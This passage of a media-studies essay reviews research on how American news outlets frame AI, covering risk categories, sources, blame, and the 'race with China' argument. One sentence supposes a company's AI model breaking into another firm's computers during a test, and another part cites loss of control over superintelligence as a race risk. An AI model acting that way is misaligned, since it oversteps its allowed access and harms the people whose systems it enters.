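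The search also missed some articles that used the four frames. When the researchers checked a sample of 250, they found "only six" such misses, or 2.4 percent. At that rate, the search would have missed about 3,000 articles among the 125,567, nearly as many as it found. The sample was small, so the true number could easily be half or twice that. The ranking of the frames might still hold, but the claim that so few articles used them is much less secure.

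Imbrie and colleagues at CSET also wondered whether foreign policy insiders had hardened their language between 2012 and 2015 and so encouraged everyone else to think of AI as a race. In CSET's earlier study of three outlets, Competition's share of AI articles had fallen after 2015. The later study described those three as outlets for niche foreign policy readers, like Defense One and Foreign Affairs. In its wider set of sources, the frame persisted. Insiders may have had this influence, but Competition's share peaked in 2015 in the wider set too. If general outlets had learned the frame from specialists, one would expect a later peak there. The wider set also includes press releases and investment sites, where a competitor is often another company.

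### Which risks American outlets reported

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) found that AI coverage on the most visited free English-language news sites rose tenfold within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Keyword lists from the 2010s would fit this coverage badly, and researchers have increasingly used language models to classify it.

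*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines which AI risks national news sites in six countries cover. The researchers started with 178,172 links to articles that were published between January 2022 and October 2024 and contained an AI-related keyword. Missing pages and paywalls left them with 31,252 articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o then picked out the articles that reported a negative effect of an AI system, summarized each effect in a sentence, and assigned each summary to one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. The researchers also sorted 300 of the summaries by hand, and the model matched them well, with an average score of 0.90 out of 1.

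About 40 percent of the articles reported a harm. Of these, 7,983 came from 69 American sites.

| Category | Examples | Share of US articles that report a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Job loss, inequality, weak regulation, energy use | 37.4% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Fraud, propaganda, cyberattacks, weapons | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | Biased decisions, hateful or violent content | 20.2% |
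| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Unreliable systems, dangerous capabilities, AI acting against human goals | 20.1% |
| Misinformation | False answers, loss of a shared reality | 19.5% |
| Privacy and security | Leaked data, hacked AI systems | 14.4% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance, emotional dependence, loss of autonomy | 9.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because an article can report several harms. The harms at the top of the table are mostly immediate ones, which a newspaper can illustrate with a named victim or a layoff notice. Existential risk has no row of its own and falls mainly under the safety category, which also includes elementary mistakes by chatbots.

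The race with China is even harder to find in this table. The repository lists "competitive dynamics" as one of six subcategories under socioeconomic and environmental harms, but the study reports only the seven main categories. The subcategory also covers the race only as a danger, in which rivals hurry and release unsafe systems. An op-ed arguing that America must build faster to beat China might report no harm from AI, and then it would not be in the sample. Comparing this table with CSET's counts therefore can't show that talk of a race has faded.

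American outlets differed little from foreign ones. They gave misuse a smaller share of their attention than outlets in any other country studied, while the share in Britain and Australia was 38 percent or more. American outlets also gave safety failures a slightly larger share than most. Some foreign samples were small, with only 266 articles from Israel and 206 from South Africa.

The political leaning of an outlet mattered more. Using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, Allaham and colleagues found that 43.1 percent of harm stories in right-leaning outlets concerned misuse, the highest share of any group. Another 36.1 percent concerned discrimination and toxicity, compared with 24.9 percent in left-leaning outlets. The bias that right-leaning outlets described was against conservatives. Their stories described AI systems favoring liberal news sources, or Google's Gemini drawing the founding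 fathers as people of color. In left-leaning outlets, stories in the same category covered mortgage software that discriminated against nonwhite applicants, and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

In Entman's terms, these stories share a topic but differ in the cause, the moral judgment and probably the remedy they present. Counting topics would miss nearly all of these differences. There was a similar split within the safety category, where left-leaning outlets tended to write about systems that work badly, while right-leaning ones wrote more about systems powerful enough to destroy humanity. This split over safety may not hold more widely, because it comes from examples the researchers selected, and right-leaning outlets supplied only about 6 percent of the American articles.

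One way to judge slant in news coverage is to compare it with what researchers worry about. Misinformation was the least common of the seven risk categories in the documents behind the MIT repository, but in American news it was nearly level with discrimination and safety failures. Allaham and colleagues concluded that reporters give more weight to tangible social harms and researchers more to technical failures. Only the rankings are comparable. Researchers building a taxonomy try to list every risk, so even misinformation appeared in 46 percent of those documents, whereas a news story usually has room for one or two risks.

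### The tone of the elite newspapers

Researchers have studied The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal far more than any Washington newsletter. The most careful hand coding is in *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), which covers 208 articles about AI from July 2021 to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 points, including whether costs or benefits dominated, and generally agreed closely.

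Benefits dominated 46 percent of the articles and costs dominated 37 percent. This result depends heavily on the Journal, which published almost half the articles in the sample.

| Newspaper | Articles | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | 48 | 50% | 29% |
| The New York Times | 60 | 43% | 38% |
| The Wall Street Journal | 100 | 27% | 58% |

If each paper counted equally, the lead for benefits would shrink to about two points. The tone was most positive when the only people quoted had a stake in the product.

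Vicsek and colleagues looked mainly for hype, which they defined as extravagant expectations combined with rising media attention, and found little of it. Most articles used the language of neither hype nor disappointment, though disappointment was more common than hype. When hype did appear, it usually took up a sentence or two and came from someone in the industry. Disappointment could fill a whole article, such as a Times story on how IBM's Watson had failed to live up to its publicity. Nine articles in ten focused on the present. The most common complaint, made in 53 percent of articles, was that AI had technical shortcomings. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

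This is good evidence of a cautious tone, but a cautious tone can still mislead. On June 29, 2022, a Journal article reported researchers' view that it was time to "reset expectations" for AI. ChatGPT came out five months later, and readers who had concluded that progress would be slow and incremental were badly prepared for what followed. The study also covers a lull between a 2019 peak in the three papers' coverage and a surge in 2023, so it can't rule out hype in busier years.

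Williams (2025) looked at the same newspapers two years later in *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech. Williams read 100 randomly chosen articles from each and grouped them into themes without fixing the categories in advance. This produced eight frames: whether the AI boom was a bubble, how automation would affect jobs, misuse and false information, ethics, policy and governance, social and cultural change, environmental damage, and technical progress with its possible dangers.

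The fears in these articles centered on disinformation, job losses, biased algorithms, environmental harm and existential risk. Two of these had hardly appeared in the 2021–22 sample. None of the eight frames is named after China, though a story about chip exports could fit under policy and governance. Thematic analysis is good for finding frames that nobody thought to search for, but it does not measure how common each one is, so we cannot tell from the list whether existential risk got as much space as job losses.

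*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found similar themes in the Times and the Journal, which most often discussed the technology's effects on society and the economy.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), a much larger study, suggests that some of the caution has little to do with AI. It covers 8,924 articles about AI published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 newspapers and broadcasters in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The North American sources were the three elite newspapers and Canada's Globe and Mail. Two language models summarized the moral of each article in a sentence, then in a few keywords. The morals of North American articles leaned toward skepticism, risk, exploitation and greed, and away from progress, prosperity and cooperation.

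The researchers compared these articles with 4,000 others that mentioned AI, or seemed to, without being about it. In North America, an article had an estimated 33 percent chance of being negative if it was about AI and 41 percent if it wasn't. Elsewhere both figures were much lower. North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5 points after the researchers adjusted for how negative the articles were. They concluded that most of the caution reflects a general habit of negative storytelling.

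That may be right, but the test is weaker than it looks. According to the published prompts, the models rated how each story represented AI rather than the story's general mood. That rating makes little sense for articles that aren't about AI, and the original search even picked up stories about Air India. Adjusting for the rating is also nearly circular, since a story that portrays AI negatively will usually have a cautionary moral. The list of cautionary keywords was also broad, including "trust," "justice" and "security." The foreign sources included China Daily, a state newspaper that sets a low bar for critical reporting.

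When Piper and Pearman sorted the North American articles by industry, politics had the most negative coverage of the 15 largest, while coverage of healthcare, semiconductors and finance was less negative. People who read about AI mainly in political news will probably get a gloomier picture of it than those who read the business pages.

### Does the press feed hype, or doom?

Critics accuse the press of hyping AI. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing." It also quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who complained that news organizations hype each new wave of AI without checking what they printed about earlier ones. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had made a similar complaint in The Washington Post in June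 2022, urging journalists to hold companies to account instead of being dazzled.

Brause's review appeared in 2023, so most of the coverage it examined must predate ChatGPT. Later work is more mixed. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of The New York Times and two foreign newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023. The reporters were fascinated by systems like ChatGPT, but their coverage was more critical than is usually claimed. By contrast, Nakamura (2025) studied newspaper articles from 2024 for a thesis, reading 366 of them closely, and found that the articles often stressed economic progress and played down structural harms.

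It is odd that Nakamura and Williams could study the same year and come away with such different impressions. I suspect both are right.

An article can mention job losses and privacy concerns, as many of Nakamura's did, and still give the impression that these problems come with progress and that nobody in particular is to blame.

Some of the disagreement also comes from whether articles discuss AI's present or its future. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, articles that looked only at the present leaned toward AI's drawbacks, while most of those that compared the present with the future predicted that AI would improve. Critics of hype and defenders of the press could therefore both find plenty of support in coverage that criticizes current AI but is optimistic about how it will develop.

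The accusation that coverage dwells on doom is easier to check, at least roughly. Across the six countries that Allaham and colleagues studied, 2,366 of the 31,252 articles, or under 8 percent, reported a harm in the safety category. That category also includes unreliable chatbots and algorithms that nobody could explain, so articles about AI escaping human control must have been a smaller share still. The repository puts weapons under misuse, so some stories about mass harm would have been counted there, but these concern people using AI to kill, not AI acting on its own. On this evidence, warnings of extinction did not dominate coverage between 2022 and 2024. They may still have dominated particular weeks or front pages, since the count gives a passing mention the same weight as a headline.

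### What the counts leave out

A bigger sample doesn't solve these problems. *Framing Generative AI Governance in Online News* (Couaran, Pathania and Nair, 2026) collected 1.1 million articles from around the world, published between November 2022 and June 2026, and confirmed at least one of six frames in 40.8 percent of them, compared with CSET's 2.6 percent. Its share is higher because it selected articles that already touched on governance and searched for broader frames with many more terms. The most suspect figure is the 16.6 percent of articles with the regulation frame, which the paper says is probably too high because the words used to select articles overlap with the words that define the frame. The paper also combines job losses and national competition in a single frame, so its published categories cannot show whether talk of a race with China has grown.

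Some scholars would say that most of these studies do not measure frames at all. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) follows an approach that breaks each frame into Entman's four elements. By that standard, finding "arms race" near "AI" is at best a sign that the article may use a frame. A coder would still have to establish whether the article blames anyone for the race and whether it recommends winning or ending it.

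Counting stories also can't show how much coverage a risk deserves. If a fifth of all stories about harm concern safety failures, that may be too many or too few depending on how dangerous AI is, which coding more articles won't settle. Most counts also treat articles as equal, although a paragraph in Playbook may reach the people drafting a rule, while a post on Forbes, the largest American source in the risk study, reaches hardly anyone with influence over it.

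The most useful test for a Washington slant would be to compare national and local news. If local stories were mostly about data centers, schools and layoffs, while national ones focused on chips and Congress, that would be evidence of a difference in perspective. *3DLNews* (2024) is a free collection of local news articles from all 50 states, published between 1996 and 2024. Researchers have begun to use it to compare how local and national outlets frame AI policy, but nobody seems to have published frame counts yet. They will have to be careful with wire stories. Many local papers reprint articles from a news agency's Washington bureau, and a study that counted these as local would find agreement between local and national news partly because the same articles were in both samples.

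The largest gap in the research is on Washington outlets. Roll Call supplied 13 of the 7,983 American articles in the risk study, and most of the other recent work concerns elite newspapers. No study appears to have isolated Politico, Axios or Punchbowl News after 2023. This is probably partly because researchers usually collect public web pages, while newsletters arrive by email and Politico Pro is available only to subscribers. A team could subscribe for a few months and compare how these outlets, an elite newspaper and several local newspapers cover the same event, such as a vote on preemption. For now, the claim that Washington outlets frame AI differently from the rest of the national press rests on examples like Curi's articles and on 104 uses of a frame in Politico and CQ Roll Call, all from before ChatGPT.

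## Who gets quoted, and who is held responsible?

Suppose a school district drops an AI tutor because it kept teaching children wrong answers. A company spokesman says the teachers needed more training. A parent says the district tested an unfinished product on her son, and a state legislator complains that no law required anyone to check it first. Each has named a problem and a cause and hinted at a remedy, which in Entman's terms is most of a frame. A reporter with time for one phone call may set the story's frame by choosing whom to call, without deciding to take a side.

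Researchers call this kind of access to the news "standing." *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) explains that people with standing appear as agents who argue for themselves, rather than only as people others discuss. An article about layoffs, for example, gives workers no standing if it mentions them throughout but never presents their own arguments.

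### Where the "industry-led" finding comes from

The best-known claim about AI sourcing, that industry leads the coverage, comes from a 2018 study of Britain by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. The study, *An Industry-Led Debate* by Brennen and Nielsen, examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream outlets. An industry product, initiative or announcement prompted nearly 60 percent of the articles. Industry also supplied 33 percent of the unique sources, almost twice as many as academia. Nielsen later restated these figures in the Reuters Institute article on AI hype.

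The 60 percent figure matters more than the 33 percent figure. Two-thirds of the sources came from outside industry, but companies often decided when the conversation took place and what it was about. A professor who gets a call about a product launch can criticize the product, but she has less chance to ask whether the city should be buying such products at all. Brennen and Nielsen concluded that the coverage often amplified self-interested claims about AI's value and treated the technology mainly as a private commercial concern, which left little role for public action.

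### Whom American newspapers quote

Vicsek and colleagues also recorded the sources in the 208 articles they studied from the three elite newspapers. An article could cite several kinds of source, so the rows in this table overlap.

| Source | Articles citing one | Mostly about costs | Mostly about benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company or business | 155 | 47 | 79 |
| Researcher or other expert outside companies | 134 | 46 | 58 |
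| Government official or politician | 35 | 22 | 5 |
| Former company employee | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| Activist | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Business voices appeared in three out of four articles, and activists in one out of 26. A critical story could easily lead a reporter to quote critics, rather than the critics making the story critical. A reporter already investigating a biased hiring program will look for an activist who knows about it, while a reporter covering a product launch will call the company.

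Many of the researchers in the row for outside experts were describing systems they were building themselves, so they were not disinterested even though they held university posts. Vicsek and colleagues found a favorable tone when only developers spoke, and this applied to academic developers as well as companies.

Officials appeared in only 17 percent of the articles in Vicsek's study, whereas they voiced 68 percent of the opinions in Bennett's study of contra coverage. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is a share of articles and the other a share of opinions, but the gap is very large. If elite newspapers indexed their AI coverage to anyone in 2021 and 2022, they indexed it more to companies and researchers than to Congress.

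Hanna Barakat counted people instead of articles in a study of The New York Times for The Maybe, a firm that works on the politics of technology. *Selective Perspectives* reports that 67 percent of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry and 6 percent in civil society organizations. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) dates the articles to January through March 2024. The difference between this 67 percent and the British 33 percent does not show that industry's share has doubled, because the studies cover different countries and years, and one quarter of one newspaper can depend heavily on a few big corporate stories.

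Barakat also found that the Times tended to call people from industry "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert." Barakat thought the label implied that real expertise belongs to insiders. Some readers may take it that way, but reporters also use "outside" to signal that a source has no stake in the product, which is a reason to trust her. Barakat's complaint about vague language is weaker still. The word "chatbot" appeared 180 times and the terms for the underlying technology fewer than 20 times, as one would expect from a newspaper trying to keep its readers' attention.

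The Times reported that technology leaders were taking advantage of anti-China feeling in Washington, and that civil society groups and academics feared that talk of competition would hurt efforts to regulate AI. The reporter challenged the race frame, but named the industry's experts and left the critics anonymous, so readers learned of the objection but not of anyone who could defend it.

The Maybe's *Insight Session* announcement for Barakat's talk describes a group that challenges "the power and politics of tech," so The Maybe is not a neutral observer. That doesn't justify dismissing the percentages, but it makes an independent recount worthwhile.

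### How much framing reporters do themselves

Zai and colleagues had coders record who voiced each frame, which comes closer to showing whether sources set the frames. The 1,588 articles were published between November 2020 and November 2022 in eight newspapers from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The American papers were The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post. The published results pool all four countries, so they are only a rough guide to American coverage.

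Journalists themselves voiced 62.6 percent of the frames, business 13.4 percent, scientists 11.5 percent and politicians 3.2 percent. Of the frames not voiced by journalists, business supplied about 36 percent, close to its share of sources in the British study, and scientists about 31 percent.

The figure for journalists seems to show that reporters do most of the framing in their own words, which would weaken the idea that choosing a source means choosing a frame. But those words can come from a press release or a briefing by an unnamed executive, and a coder who sees only the finished article can't tell. Still, the finding means that counting quotations misses a good deal of how a frame gets into print. Zai and colleagues suggest that one reason for the journalists' large share is that AI debates in those years mostly followed events, with no election or bill to organize them, and reporters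 have more say in such debates.

Politicians and business people were the most euphoric about AI and tended to predict economic gains. Civil society speakers were the most critical, and described AI in apocalyptic terms more often than euphoric ones. The ethics frame was the least common of the six frames.

The finding about politicians and the table above, in which articles citing officials were mostly about costs, can both be true. Vicsek's coders judged the whole article, while Zai's judged what each speaker said. For example, a senator may promise that AI will bring jobs to his state in an article that is mainly about wrongful arrests.

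Zai and colleagues also ran the articles through software that looked for named people and organizations. It attributed 33 percent of the voices to politicians, ten times the coders' figure. The software could not reliably distinguish politicians who spoke from those who were only mentioned, and it missed most journalists because reporters rarely name themselves. A finding that "politicians dominate AI coverage" may therefore depend on whether a person or a program did the counting.

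This evidence predates the surge in coverage after ChatGPT, and politicians have since become far more involved in AI. Zai and colleagues expected AI to become more political as it grew in importance. A study of preemption stories from 2026 would probably find many more officials quoted, but nobody seems to have published one.

### Who is to blame, and who should fix it

Readers also learn from a story who caused a problem and who should solve it, even when the reporter never quotes those people. Lee and Park examined how The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal assign responsibility for the ethical problems of generative AI. The newspapers assigned responsibility to society more often than to individuals, both for creating the problems and for solving them.

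This counts against the suspicion that elite newspapers hold individual users responsible for AI's problems, expecting them to check chatbots' answers and supervise their children. It is weaker evidence about whether anyone powerful gets the blame, because responsibility at the level of society could lie with AI companies, with Congress, or with nobody in particular. A writer who says that "society must grapple with deepfakes" has assigned responsibility without naming anyone whom readers could sue or vote out of office.

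Fairness & Accuracy In Reporting (FAIR), a progressive media watchdog, argued in 2023 that reporters were letting Congress escape blame for its inaction on AI. Its critique, *Mainstream Media Gives Congress an Unearned Redemption Arc on AI*, carried by Common Dreams, objected to a story then common in the national press, that lawmakers want to regulate AI but cannot keep up with it. NPR asked whether politicians could "catch up," and the Times reported that lawmakers had long struggled to understand new inventions. Such coverage attributes inaction to the difficulty of the subject and presents time and education as the remedy.

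The critique makes two good points against this frame. First, the European Union was already advancing an AI law, and its leaders were not computer scientists either. Second, the Times had compared AI to steam trains, noting that Congress took more than 50 years to control railroad prices, but regulating prices doesn't require understanding a steam engine. Congress may have been slow because it preferred to leave the railroads alone, and the same could be true of AI.

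FAIR's example of flattering coverage was Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat whom several outlets praised for taking evening classes in AI. Beyer had traded shares in Microsoft and Google's parent company while he sat on a House subcommittee that oversaw technology. The Times had reported those trades in 2022, but its admiring article about the classes the next year left them out. FAIR's complaint about the omission is reasonable, and the newspaper could have mentioned the trades in one sentence.

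But FAIR's argument from stock ownership goes too far. FAIR reasoned that members who had profited from AI companies must be able to learn about AI quickly, but people often buy shares in companies whose products they don't understand. It also listed Representative Ro Khanna, who had owned stock in almost 900 companies, according to the Times. Holdings that broad give him an interest in the whole stock market, and it is hard to see how that would explain his views on AI in particular.

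The critique was more persuasive about remedies. The Times wrote that Congress and the Biden administration had "leaned on" technology executives for "guidance on regulation," and that a closed-door session with them would help educate members of Congress. Civil rights and labor groups were also going to the session but received much less attention. Coverage like this presents the companies that may have caused a problem as the natural choice to solve it.

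### The Musk trial as a contest between rivals

Andy Lee Roth of Project Censored, a group that promotes independent journalism and media literacy, made a related argument about the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of enriching themselves by betraying its founding mission to benefit humanity. The judge dismissed the case on May 18 after the jury found that Musk had sued too late (PBS News Hour, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

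Roth (2026), in *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites*, argued that newspapers covered the trial between Musk and Altman as a fight between two famous men and ignored what it meant for everyone else. Roth drew examples from 104 articles in a database of major daily newspapers. Reporters called the two men "titans" and described their personalities, their power struggles and the clothes they wore to court. The Times said that the trial offered a close look at how two men together worth more than $670 billion behave under pressure. Roth found a rare exception in a Times article that quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers, as saying that AI was "less regulated in America than sandwiches."

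Roth drew examples from the 104 articles but never says in the op-ed how many of them fit the pattern. The wider stakes also received some coverage outside the daily newspapers. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026) included Max Chafkin's view that the trial had become a public test of the whole AI industry's credibility.

The reporters could also argue that the court itself made the case about the two men. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyers on the opening day that the trial was not about AI's safety risks. She later remarked that the case came down to whom the jurors would believe, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). Articles about whether Altman seemed honest on the witness stand therefore addressed the central question in the courtroom, though coverage of the clothes is harder to defend this way.

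Still, reporters were free to go beyond the arguments the judge's ruling allowed lawyers to make. They could easily have found someone to quote. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), for example, offered journalists an interview with Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who studies the limits of self-regulation by technology companies. Newspapers published more than a hundred articles about the trial, so they had room for a few about who should govern a company like OpenAI.

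Roth also claimed that covering AI as a contest makes the public less informed and more distrustful. The evidence comes from "horse race" coverage of elections, which *Jockeying for attention* (Roth and Voitl, 2024) used as a model for understanding AI news. The comparison is plausible but untested. Unlike voters who read about polls, readers of AI news don't get to choose the winner.

Roth and FAIR are advocacy-minded critics who start from the view that corporate media serve powerful interests, and they chose examples to illustrate it. The examples are real and sometimes damning, but we can't infer from them how often such coverage occurs.

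### The case for quoting powerful people

The simplest reply to all these critics is that officials and executives make the decisions. Altman can delay a model and a committee chair can block a bill, but a sociologist who studies AI can do neither. Readers need to know what decision-makers intend, and reporters can often find out only by asking them. Decision-makers also have information that nobody else has. If a company's model breaks into another firm's computers during a test, the company's staff will know first, and a reporter who refuses to rely on industry sources will miss the story.

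Journalists can also quote people without deferring to them. Vicsek and colleagues found 52 articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, and about a fifth of these still focused mainly on drawbacks because the journalists added their own criticism. This happened in 38 percent of such articles at The New York Times, compared with 7 percent at The Wall Street Journal. Counting sources alone would make the two newspapers' articles look equally deferential to industry.

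I think this reply works for facts and intentions but not for remedies. An executive knows what her company's model can do and when the company plans to release it. That does not make her an authority on how much risk of unemployment an accountant should accept, or on whether states should keep their own laws. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) lists a variety of relevant voices, including activists, academics and ordinary civilians, among the main principles of quality in journalism. Reporters can follow that principle without giving everyone equal space. They could rely on the company for what happened and ask a wider range of people what to do about it.

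### How to tell indexing from ordinary news judgment

Most of the evidence so far shows that powerful people get quoted a lot, which both theories predict. Reporters will quote many officials and executives if they look for people with information and authority, and also if they index their coverage to official opinion. No sponsor has to pay for this in either case.

The theories differ on whether reporters keep quoting outsiders when officials change their minds. Suppose the leaders of both parties agreed on a preemption bill next spring. Under ordinary news judgment, reporters would still consider a law professor who had found a serious flaw in the bill worth quoting, because the flaw would still be there. Under indexing, they would gradually stop quoting her once no prominent politician shared her objection. If a few senators later broke with their leaders, reporters would start calling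 her again about the same objection.

To test this, researchers would need to follow one issue for months and record both the opinions reporters print and who holds them, because an activist who repeats a senator's argument adds a voice to the coverage but no new view. They would also need to separate the effect of politicians agreeing from the effect of there being less news. When politicians settle an issue, they usually hold fewer hearings and votes, so critics may disappear from coverage simply because there is less to report. Bennett's contra study avoided much of this problem because the aid was still major news when opposition on the Times's opinion pages fell.

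The same test would work for companies. If reporters index AI coverage to chief executives, researchers who want to slow AI development should get more space when an executive agrees with them and less when executives unite against them. None of the studies described here tracked sources this way. They show who was quoted in a particular period, and Barakat's covers only three months. Competition with China would be a good first topic to test, because the two political parties have largely agreed about it while disputes over chip exports have kept it in the news.

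## Do Americans accept the frame of a race with China?

Competition was the most common of the four frames that CSET counted before ChatGPT. Calling AI a race with China does more than add drama, because in Washington the word usually comes with an argument against regulation. People can accept some steps of that argument and reject others. It runs roughly like this:

1. The United States and China are in a race with a finish line.
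2. Coming second would be dangerous for the United States.
3. Rules on AI companies slow the country that is ahead.
4. Therefore, rules on AI companies are dangerous.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a rule that slows American companies might also prevent a disaster. It follows only if the lost speed would do more harm than the rule would prevent. Politicians seldom state this premise, although it needs evidence more than the others do.

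### How politicians make the argument and reporters repeat it

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, summarized most of the argument when he announced a hearing for May 2025. He said in the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." The hearing was titled "Winning the AI Race," and its stated purpose was to examine how removing regulatory barriers could secure American dominance. All four witnesses were senior executives, from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power.

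Cruz added the second premise after the hearing. In the Fox Business headline *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, "catastrophic" is in quotation marks but "AI race" is not. Cruz also reported that all four witnesses had called a "heavy-handed" European approach disastrous. This is weak support for the third premise, because hardly anyone defends heavy-handed rules and the witnesses' own companies would have had to obey them. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down," as Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, so at least one witness thought the country could have some rules and still win.

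The White House published its AI Action Plan two months later. According to its introduction, quoted in TIME (2025), the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan's first group of proposals includes a section headed "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

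The introduction also compares this race to the space race. The moon landing gave the space race an obvious end, but the race for dominance has no such end, because a country that achieves dominance has to keep it. In September 2026, President Trump said that the United States was already ahead of China and that he wanted to "keep it that way." A promise to regulate after winning therefore sets no date for regulation.

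Trump was answering a question about whether the industry should slow down. Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace the day before, and Altman and Elon Musk had agreed with him. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted guardrails so that AI "doesn't run away," but he thought losing the lead to China would threaten national security.

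Reporters questioned some premises more than others. The Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* (2025) described regulatory barriers that the White House "asserts" slow innovation, leaving readers free to doubt the claim. AFP's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* (2025) likewise attributed to the administration the view that military and economic supremacy depend on AI. But AFP referred to "big tech's race to stay ahead of China" in its own voice.

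The September coverage was similar. The Associated Press pointed out that Trump offered no specific rules, and that pioneers of the industry had raised the concerns he blamed on negative forces. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, called the need to outpace China Trump's "belief." But nobody the Associated Press quoted disputed that there was a race. These articles are too few to show how often reporters leave the first premise unchallenged, but they fit Bennett's indexing hypothesis, because officials and executives were arguing about rules and almost none questioned whether the race existed.

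### Does a lead last, and what is it worth?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and asks whether it would serve its own goal, national security. Giving up safety rules would make sense only if an American lead lasted, the rules caused a delay long enough to matter, and getting ahead added more security than hasty deployment removed.

The evidence against a lasting American lead comes mostly from tests of AI models. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent in January 2024 and by 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. China narrowed these gaps with about a tenth of America's computing power and far less private investment ($9.3 billion in 2024, against $109 billion). Abiri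 attributes this to cheaper training, the open publication of many models, and researchers taking what they knew from one employer to the next.

These figures are less decisive than they look. They end in early 2025, several generations of models ago. A test also can't measure a lead once both countries' models answer nearly every question correctly, and by 2024 the best models were close to that point on MMLU.

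On delay, Abiri rightly points out that China regulates AI too. Since 2023, it has required security assessments before companies offer generative AI to the public, so American companies are competing with rivals that also face rules. But Abiri's own example of Baidu, whose chatbot Chinese regulators held back for about six months, suggests that rules can slow a company down. Beijing seems to have worried about this, because it dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules.

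Abiri's other examples come largely from outside AI. The American drug regulator cut its median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed and funded the process. Better-run oversight can therefore be faster, but a ten-month review would still use up most of a lead that lasts only months. British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but the regulator had chosen those firms, and investors might have favored them anyway. Abiri concedes that bad rules do real damage. American banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. It is fair to conclude that the delay depends on the rule, and that is enough to refute the claim that any rule endangers the lead.

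Abiri thinks that security would suffer most, first from cyberattacks and disinformation, then from easier access to biological weapons, and eventually from AI systems that nobody can control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) is mainly about that last danger, and describes three ways a race to build AI far more capable than people could go wrong.

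The United States could lose the race. The race could also start a war, since each side would find the other's AI hard to measure and might strike before its rival gained a decisive advantage. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be an obvious flashpoint. Or the winner could fail to control the AI it had built, because a race leaves less time for safety research and makes cooperation on it harder. The space race had no equivalent of this third danger, since reaching the moon first did not risk everyone's lives.

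Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is in this race. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons programs, and in public China neither talks nor acts as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. Abiri, however, finds plenty of competitive language from Beijing. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in critical AI technologies. Both accounts can be right, because a government can want a world-leading AI industry without rushing to build superintelligence. People use the word "race" for both ambitions, so they can easily mistake evidence of the first for evidence of the second.

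The case for taking the race seriously is stronger than its slogans suggest. China is a capable competitor, and its leaders describe AI as a source of national power. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has argued that the first country to lead in AI would gain compounding advantages in spying, cyber operations and military planning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the best defense was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

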